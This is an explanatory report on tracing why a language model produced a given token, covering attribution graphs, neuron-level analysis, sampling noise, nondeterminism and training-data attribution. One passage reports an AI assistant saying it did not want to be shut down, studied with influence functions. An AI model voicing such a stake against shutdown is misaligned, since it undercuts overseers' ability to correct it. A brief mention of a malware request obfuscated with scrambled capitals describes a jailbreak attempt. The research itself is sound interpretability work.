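Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped features with similar roles by hand and found these main paths:

- "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features.
- Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, labelled "say a capital".
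- "Texas" and "say a capital" both activated "say Austin", and both also raised the "Austin" logit directly.
- "Dallas" also had direct positive links to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

The model therefore seems to have worked out the state and then its capital, while also using a more direct association between the two cities. The graph also contained a late feature that lowered the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

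To test the graph, they changed the features inside Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model wrote something other than a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model wrote "Sacramento" |

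The "California" features came from a run on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in such features gives the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the model then output the capital of whichever state the researchers had inserted. Some replacements that weren't U.S. states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

These experiments don't quite show whether the model would have written "Austin" without the "Texas" features, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, not to zero. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the prediction, perhaps because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The direct links from "Dallas" might also have been enough to produce "Austin". Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is built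 into the method, because suppressing a feature while attention stays fixed is almost certain to affect the features it links to directly. The informative results are those further along, especially the final output.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also compares the Dallas and Oakland prompts, and its results suggest which parts of the graph are specific to "Austin". It reports that 64% of early-layer features carried over when the city changed. Features of the "say Austin" type, which appeared around layer 16 on average, were specialised for a particular output.

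The same method can trace a token to features that were active well before it. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Replacing them with features for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

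### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they say that even in those, the paths they describe are a small fraction of what the model did.

One reason is reconstruction error. In the largest Haiku transcoder, the gap between predicted and real MLP outputs was 21.7% on a normalised scale, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error terms make up the difference, but they have no label and no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

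The features that remain may not interact as they do in the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to help choose what to test next, but individual links can still be wrong. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. The two responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

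Cross-layer transcoders also shorten some chains artificially. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model does build up the signal step by step, the graph no longer shows it.

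Labels introduce another kind of error. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a feature on every relevant input, which here means all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when labelling these features from text examples. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts such as "harmful request" are probably even less accurate. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

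A standard graph shows only active features, so it can miss cases where the cause is a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. When the model invents an answer about a name it half recognises, the cause may be that these features were off. They appear in the graph only if a researcher already suspects this and adds them.

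### Explaining where attention went

The original method's most serious omission is how the model computes its attention weights. In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for its answer contains a strong link from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. It doesn't show why the model copied that letter and not "A" or "C", because the method treats the attention weights that selected it as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

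Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published an extension that addresses this problem. Like ACC++, it splits a head's match score into pieces, but by feature and not by component:

match score = sum over all pairs of (feature at the reading position, feature at the position it reads) + terms for constants and errors

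It also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge. This is impractical with transcoders because the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. However, the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which makes the edges more dependent on the particular prompt.

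For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer had high match scores with "correct answer" features, which were active on the text of option B. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer shifted.

A second example was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Early heads passed the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Later heads then attended from the second "Aunt" both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these later heads could match, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated, as in the earlier experiments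 on self-repair. When they held attention in the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The extension still doesn't fully explain attention. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word had a low score. Those scores are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also left out the role of word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

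### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the original method. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes a public library from the Anthropic Fellows programme and a separate one from the research group EleutherAI. The Anthropic Fellows library supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* includes a graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, built with a separate transcoder for each layer.

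*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a mechanism that is already understood, the one GPT-2 uses to choose a number greater than an earlier one. According to the review, the replications produce mostly sensible graphs, but some parts are unreadable or missing, and error terms often block the important paths.

The review adds two cautions. First, making the replacement model's output more like the original's doesn't necessarily improve the graph. Further training of one GPT-2 transcoder reduced the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence the graph could trace through features fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Second, a transcoder can break up a mathematical structure the model uses. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a spiral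 and add them by something like rotation, whereas attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of numbers. For a single sum, both descriptions may predict the same token.

### The case for going back to neurons

Many of these problems come from the replacement model. If neurons were readable enough, a graph could use them directly, which would require no training and add no reconstruction error in the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues mentioned this option in 2025, but features did substantially better than neurons in their tests.

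Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons more promising. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. They also repeated the city, state and capital task and found small groups of neurons that corresponded to steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons altered the answer. So at least for this task, researchers could see the intermediate step without using learned features.

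In October and November 2026, two groups made the broader claim that most neurons are readable. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, notes that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in one 2023 study, and that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable in another. In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, or "pole", can have its own role. After preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. Cammarata argues that neurons can appear to mix unrelated jobs because they branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows the history.

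In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three objections. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In response, they look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than at which inputs activate it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. They interpret this vector using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

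Another objection is that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers would be hard to connect. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The remaining objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was largely true. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret the path.

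Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons matter and how well people or models can describe them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

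Critics have questioned how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But because larger models have many more neurons, the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A graph made of neurons could therefore become harder to read as models grow. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' models, whose designs aren't public, but expects at least some to carry over.

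A 2.9% rise in average error may leave most tokens unaffected but change a few completely, and the token being traced could be one of those few. Tigges and colleagues also used more units, keeping 320 neurons per layer for each token, whereas the Haiku transcoder used about 235 features per token in total. The two figures come from different models and allow different amounts of error, but they suggest that the larger error in a feature graph is partly a tradeoff for a shorter list of units.

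A graph built from neurons explains the model itself rather than a copy of it. It doesn't explain attention, though, and a link between two neurons is still a contribution that the rest of the network might have compensated for. There is some evidence that neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that changing neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, although neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

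### Drawing a graph from a saved run

Most of the work of drawing an attribution graph doesn't require rerunning the model on the prompt, given the weights and the saved residual vectors from every layer and position.

| Step | What it uses | Rerun? |
|---|---|---|
| Find active features or neurons | Saved residual vectors and the weights of the transcoder or model | No |
| Calculate error terms | MLP outputs, recalculated from the saved vectors | No |
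| Calculate edges | One backward pass per target node, with original attention weights and scales | No |
| Prune the graph | Arithmetic on the edges | No |
| Explain attention | Saved vectors at both positions and trained sparse autoencoders | No |
| Label features or neurons | Their activations on many other texts | No, but it takes forward passes on those texts |
| Suppress or swap features | A run with changed activations | Yes |

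A feature graph also needs a transcoder trained for that exact model, which takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used for AI, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. An operator can train the transcoder once, before or after the model produces the token in question, and reuse it for every later graph. Neurons need no such training, so they suit someone who has a record of one odd output but no transcoder.

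Saving only the active features would take far less space than saving residual vectors. With 4 bytes to identify each feature and 2 for its activation, 235 features come to

235 × 6 bytes = 1,410 bytes

per token, compared with about 1.3 MB for the residual vectors in the earlier 80-layer example. Such a record could show that "Texas" was active when the model wrote "Austin". It would lack the attention weights and error terms needed to calculate how much "Texas" contributed.

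Even a full record can't replace the experiments that tested the "Austin" graph. The "Sacramento" result required a pass on the Oakland prompt and another on the Dallas prompt with the features swapped. Saved activations can shorten the second pass because the method restarts the model from the last layer where the researchers made a change. The later layers still have to run.

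## Sampling noise and arithmetic differences between runs

The attribution graph for "Austin" stops at the logits, which determine only how likely each token was. If a model gives "Alice" a 73% chance and "Bob" 27%, and then writes "Bob", its heads and neurons can explain why "Bob" had a 27% chance, but the choice of "Bob" over "Alice" also depended on the random draw.

A record of the random draw takes up very little space and shows how close another token came to appearing. Rounding differences are harder to record, and they can make a rerun on the same text produce a different token even when the software makes no random draw.

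### Adding noise to the logits

There are several ways to draw a token from a given set of probabilities. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern serving software, including the widely used vLLM, relies on the Gumbel-max method because it runs efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). The software adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum:

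noisy score = logit + temperature × noise

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is, and a temperature of zero gives greedy decoding. To get the noise for one token, the software can draw a number *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and compute

noise = −ln(−ln(*u*))

Numbers produced this way follow a Gumbel distribution, and nearly nine in ten of them lie between −1 and 3. At a temperature of 1, this distribution makes each token's probability of having the highest score equal to its softmax probability.

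Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

B appears, although A had a 73% chance. Raising A's logit by more than 0.7 would have reversed the result. Halving the temperature would also have reversed it, because that halves the noise and gives A a score of 1.75 and B 1.6.

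B's lead is a sum, so the noise fits into the same accounting as the contributions of heads and MLPs:

lead of B = (logit of B − logit of A) + (noise of B − noise of A) = −1.0 + 1.7 = 0.7

A head that contributed 0.9 to B over A was necessary for B to appear, provided that nothing else would have compensated for its absence, but a head that contributed only 0.5 was not necessary. The noise was also necessary, because without it the model would have written A.

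Many systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance all but the 50 likeliest. No amount of noise could have produced a foil that the software had already discarded. (A software fault at Anthropic once excluded the likeliest tokens instead.)

### What a saved seed adds

The noise usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the seed, the sampling code and the two logits can recompute B's lead without a new forward pass. At a temperature of 1, recorded probabilities can replace the logits, since the log of their ratio is the logit difference.

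The seed alone may not be enough to reproduce a token's noise, because the generator moves along its sequence with every token. If we restart generation mid-answer with the original seed, the software applies the first token's noise to a later one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, therefore save the generator's state at every token. They report that this state takes up 16 whole numbers in PyTorch, a common software library. Saving the noise itself would take about 400 kilobytes per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries. On a server with many users, the software also has to tie the generator to each request, or a request may get different random numbers when its place in the batch changes.

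Karvonen and colleagues use shared seeds to check whether a company ran the model it advertises. They run a trusted copy of the model over the finished text, regenerate the sampling noise from the seed, and check whether the same token is selected at each position. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched. The mismatches came from small numerical differences in the logits.

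However, a single matching token is weak evidence that the model ran with the right settings. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of tokens match even when the settings were slightly wrong. They needed about 300 tokens to reliably detect weights compressed to 4 bits.

### Inferring the noise from the token

If nobody saved the seed, the token itself still gives some information about the noise, because its noisy score must have been the highest. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use this to generate noise that could have led to the observed token:

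1. Draw a noisy score for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted upwards by the logarithm of the sum of *e* to the power of each logit.
2. Draw a noisy score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the score from step 1.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its noisy score to get its noise.

In the example above, the shift in step 1 is ln(*e*² + *e*¹), or about 2.31. If the draw gives B a score of 2.2, B's noise is 1.2 and A's noise must be below 0.2. The true value of −0.5 fits, but so do −1 and 0.1. The method gives a range of possible draws and cannot recover the one that occurred.

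This affects what we can conclude. Suppose we ask what the model would have written if A's logit had been 1.0 higher:

| Noise used | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| The saved noise | 100% |
| Noise inferred from the appearance of B | 56% |
| New noise | 88% |

The inferred noise gives A a lower chance than new noise does because the appearance of B suggests that the original noise favoured B.

Inferring the sampling noise requires the logits, so it takes a rerun unless someone saved the logits or the final residual vectors. The inference also works on text the model never wrote, so finding noise that fits a text is no evidence that the model produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) infers noise from students' writing and reuses it to generate improved versions that resemble the originals.

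### Replaying the same noise

With the sampling noise fixed, a researcher can change a word in the text or a part of the model and regenerate the rest. This requires new forward passes, but any difference in the output can't be due to a new random draw.

Chatzi and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for a story, and it wrote about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story later turned towards a happy ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

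They also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated what followed, using two models. On average, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the noise. The method should produce this result, so the result doesn't show that the model "would have" written the new text in any deeper sense.

A third experiment shows why it can help to hold the sampling noise fixed. The Llama model invented census records for 114 people, and the median income was the same for men and women. The researchers then switched each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Switching men to women left most of their incomes the same or lower, and switching women to men left most of theirs the same or higher. Comparing the medians alone would have missed this effect.

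Ravfogel and colleagues used a known editing method to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris, inferred the sampling noise behind them and replayed that noise in the edited model. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the new sentences and still in Paris in 45.4%. The researchers had selected sentences that mentioned Paris, so the inferred noise tends to favour that word, and the 45.4% isn't the edited model's usual error rate.

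The edit also affected unrelated text. With the noise replayed, the edited model's continuations of random Wikipedia sentences differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The other interventions tested, such as steering a model's activations, had larger side effects.

### Different samplers, different answers

Inverse transform sampling is another common way to draw a token. It gives each token a section of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the token's probability, and picks the token whose section contains a random point. It produces the same probabilities as Gumbel-max, but the two methods can lead to different conclusions about which token would have been drawn if the probabilities had been different.

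Suppose a change to the prompt makes "Alice" less likely, while "Bob" and "Carol" keep the same odds relative to each other:

| | "Alice" | "Bob" | "Carol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Original section | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 |
| New probability | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| New section | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1 |

If the random point is 0.7, the original token is "Bob" and the new one is "Carol". But if "Bob" came first on the line, every point that originally produced "Bob" would do so again. The order of the tokens therefore determines whether the same random point produces a different token, even though it doesn't affect their probabilities.

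With Gumbel-max, "Bob" would appear again whatever the order. The noise stays fixed, so the lead of "Bob" over "Carol" can change only if their logit difference changes. This illustrates counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original only if the change raises the ratio of its probability to the original token's. Gumbel-max always has this property when it draws from the full vocabulary, but Chatzi and colleagues warn that discarding unlikely tokens removes the guarantee. They also found that replaying the random numbers used in inverse transform sampling kept the text closer to the original than new draws did, but not as close as replaying Gumbel noise did.

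Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a result from the study of human choice. If a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest sum, only Gumbel noise produces softmax probabilities when there are more than two options. But a sampler can also produce those probabilities without adding noise to the logits, as inverse transform sampling does. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that Gumbel-max isn't the only stable method.

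Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that probabilities alone can't determine what a model would have answered to a different prompt. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a model answers "yes" half the time to each of two questions, and its sampler picks the answer by flipping a coin. One possible sampler picks "yes" for either question on heads. Another picks "yes" for the first question on heads but "no" for the second. If the model answered "yes" to the first question, the coin landed heads. With the same flip, the answer to the second question would have been "yes" with the first sampler and "no" with the other.

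Beckers proposes treating the draw as pure chance, so the answer is the set of probabilities for the changed prompt. Stability then becomes an optional preference for outputs close to the original. It can get in the way when we're looking for small changes to a prompt that would have led to a very different output.

When a real system produces a token, though, its sampler is part of the cause. If the software used Gumbel-max and someone saved the random number generator's state, replaying the noise shows what that program would have computed. Stability is then a property of the program, but we have to assume it if we don't know which sampler the software used.

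Even a correct replay may not answer the intended question, because the noise is tied to tokens rather than their meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 might have meant facing the animal. Noise inferred from the first choice would still make "2" more likely, even though the cautious choice would then have a different number.

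### Why a rerun can differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the same model and text should always give the same token. In practice they often don't, because rounding depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, for example:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230 + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,230 + 8 = 1,240

In the first line, each sum of 1,234 rounds back down to 1,230. In the second, 1,238 rounds up.

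The main cause of arithmetic differences between runs is batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, which changes with the number of people using it. People often blame the parallel parts of a GPU, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, shows that this is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

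*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. With one request, the GPU splits the sum between the units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each unit handles whole requests and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of your result, even though no information passes between the requests.

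Thinking Machines tested the effect on Qwen3-235B. At a temperature of zero, they gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They diverged at the 103rd token, where the birthplace began. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

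An analysis of heads and neurons could explain why the two continuations had nearly equal scores in those eight completions. But rounding determined which one the model produced, and the rounding depended on what else the server was doing. Someone who saved only the text and the weights could not know this.

Such flips are rare for any one token, but a single flip can change the rest of an answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then diverged quickly after the first mismatch. Supplying the original text up to a token is therefore a safer way to examine that token in a rerun than having the model write the answer again from the start.

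A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same token at higher temperatures, because rounding can still change which token has the highest noisy score when the lead is tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that a different order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers.

### Making runs repeatable

To prevent this, Thinking Machines proposed adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. In attention, for example, GPU software often divides a long text into equal pieces and chooses the number of pieces to keep the processor busy. The new version uses a fixed piece size instead, so it might always split 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With similar changes to matrix multiplication and normalisation, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

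Batch invariance slowed generation. A smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown can affect everyone who shares the server. In their test with 11 requests, making the answer repeatable for a single user reduced total output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

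Two systems from 2026 reduce this slowdown by relying on a weaker property. For most operations, a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch size is fixed. LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them in fixed-size batches and goes back if one differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatable answers can skip the check. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues report that CoRun processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant software in the same time.

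A rerun usually processes the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. Like a change in batch size, this can change the order of additions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logits were identical to the last bit either way. It compared standard vLLM, the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang (another serving system), and its own system, also called Vosti. The table shows how many pairs of results matched.

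| System | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama, one at a time or all at once | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma, one at a time or all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

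The repeatable modes in the table all use attention software written in the Triton language. With different attention software, SGLang's mode also matched every pair for Llama, but not for Gemma. A setting labelled "deterministic" may therefore not recover the exact numbers behind a token, though a mismatch in the last bit rarely changes the token itself.

Qin and colleagues also used computer-checked proofs to show that changes in batching, scheduling and stored keys and values can't affect Vosti's logits, provided the compiler and a few other parts work correctly. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

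These guarantees apply to a fixed set-up. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on verifiable AI output, reports that 10,000 test runs on two machines with the same type of GPU matched exactly. Between two different types of GPU, the logits differed by about one part in ten million.

If serving is repeatable, an operator could save the text, the generator's state and a note of the exact software and hardware, then later recompute the activations bit for bit instead of storing 1.3 MB per token. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a way to compress activations into a fingerprint of a few bytes, which could help check that the recomputed values match the originals. Recomputing the activations would still be a rerun, and it would work only while someone kept the old weights, the software and a suitable GPU.

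## What training data can be linked to a token

With repeatable software and a saved seed, an operator can recompute exactly how a model's weights led to "Austin". But the weights came from training, so we can also ask which training data made the model likely to write that word. This could mean three different things:

- Which training documents contain the same text?
- Which training examples raised the probability of this token?
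- What would the model have written if it had never seen those examples?

A text search can find matching documents in seconds without using the model. Estimating which examples raised the token's probability requires a gradient from the original input. Only retraining can show what would have happened without those examples. Removing the examples with the highest estimates changed a model far more than removing random ones in some tests, but made no clear difference in others.

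### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all that text for every response would take too long, so the system uses an index built in advance, called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The index sorts all the suffixes in the training data, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the software finds where it would fall in that order. One of the two suffixes on either side of that point shares the longest opening with the phrase, so checking both gives the longest match in the corpus.

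The system processes a response as follows:

1. It looks up the text that starts at each token of the response and keeps the longest match from each position, unless a longer match already contains it. A match can't continue past a full stop or line break.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long matches with unusual words.
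3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. It ran on a computer without GPUs, with the index stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

OLMoTrace needs only the output text and the training data, so it doesn't require rerunning the model. But a match between them doesn't show that the model used or needed the matching document. In one example, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line of working appears word for word in its training data. The model may have copied that line, or it may have learned the calculation from thousands of similar ones. Liu and colleagues warn users not to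 treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

Matching also finds phrases, while we are asking why the model produced one token rather than its foil. The same kind of index can count phrases, so we could compare how often "the capital of Texas is" is followed by "Austin" and by "Houston". This would show an association in the data, the lowest rung of the causal ladder. Even if the search finds nothing, the model may have learned the answer from documents that word it differently.

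### The influence function for one token

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The method comes from statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

To apply it to one token, we start with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that token:

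loss of the token = −log(probability of "Austin" given the text before it)

Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all the training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because the pulls of the different examples balance out. If we give one document a little extra weight, its pull is no longer balanced and the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on the curvature, this time of the average loss as the parameters change:

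curvature × shift in parameters = −extra weight × document's gradient

Dividing by the curvature gives the shift. With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix (the Hessian), so we multiply by its inverse instead:

shift in parameters = −extra weight × inverse curvature × document's gradient

The token's loss changes by its own gradient times this shift. Since a fall in the loss is a rise in the log-probability, the two minus signs cancel:

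influence = token's gradient · inverse curvature · document's gradient

In a model with a single parameter, a token gradient of −2, a document gradient of −3 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of (−2) × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. The influence is positive because raising the parameter makes both the token and the document more likely. Leaving the document out of a training set of 1,000 corresponds to an extra weight of −1/1,000, so the token's log-probability would fall by 0.0015 and its probability by about 0.15%.

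A foil fits in easily. Subtracting a document's influence on "Houston" from its influence on "Austin" gives its influence on the logit difference.

Influence functions can find connections that a text search would miss. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so the top few leave out much of what shaped a typical output.

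### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the curvature is positive in every direction. Training usually stops before that, and in some directions the curvature may be zero or negative. Researchers therefore use a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant, known as damping, so that it can be inverted.

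Grosse and colleagues note that influence functions for neural networks approximate a local response, in which the model stays close to its trained parameters, and that they match the effects of retraining poorly. The researchers checked their estimates against this local response, not against models retrained without the documents.

The matrix is also far too large to store, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, which summarise the layer's input activations and the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with two matrices of about 17 million entries each. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, also corrects the estimated curvature in each direction using measured gradients. Simpler methods leave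 out the curvature and just compare the two gradients.

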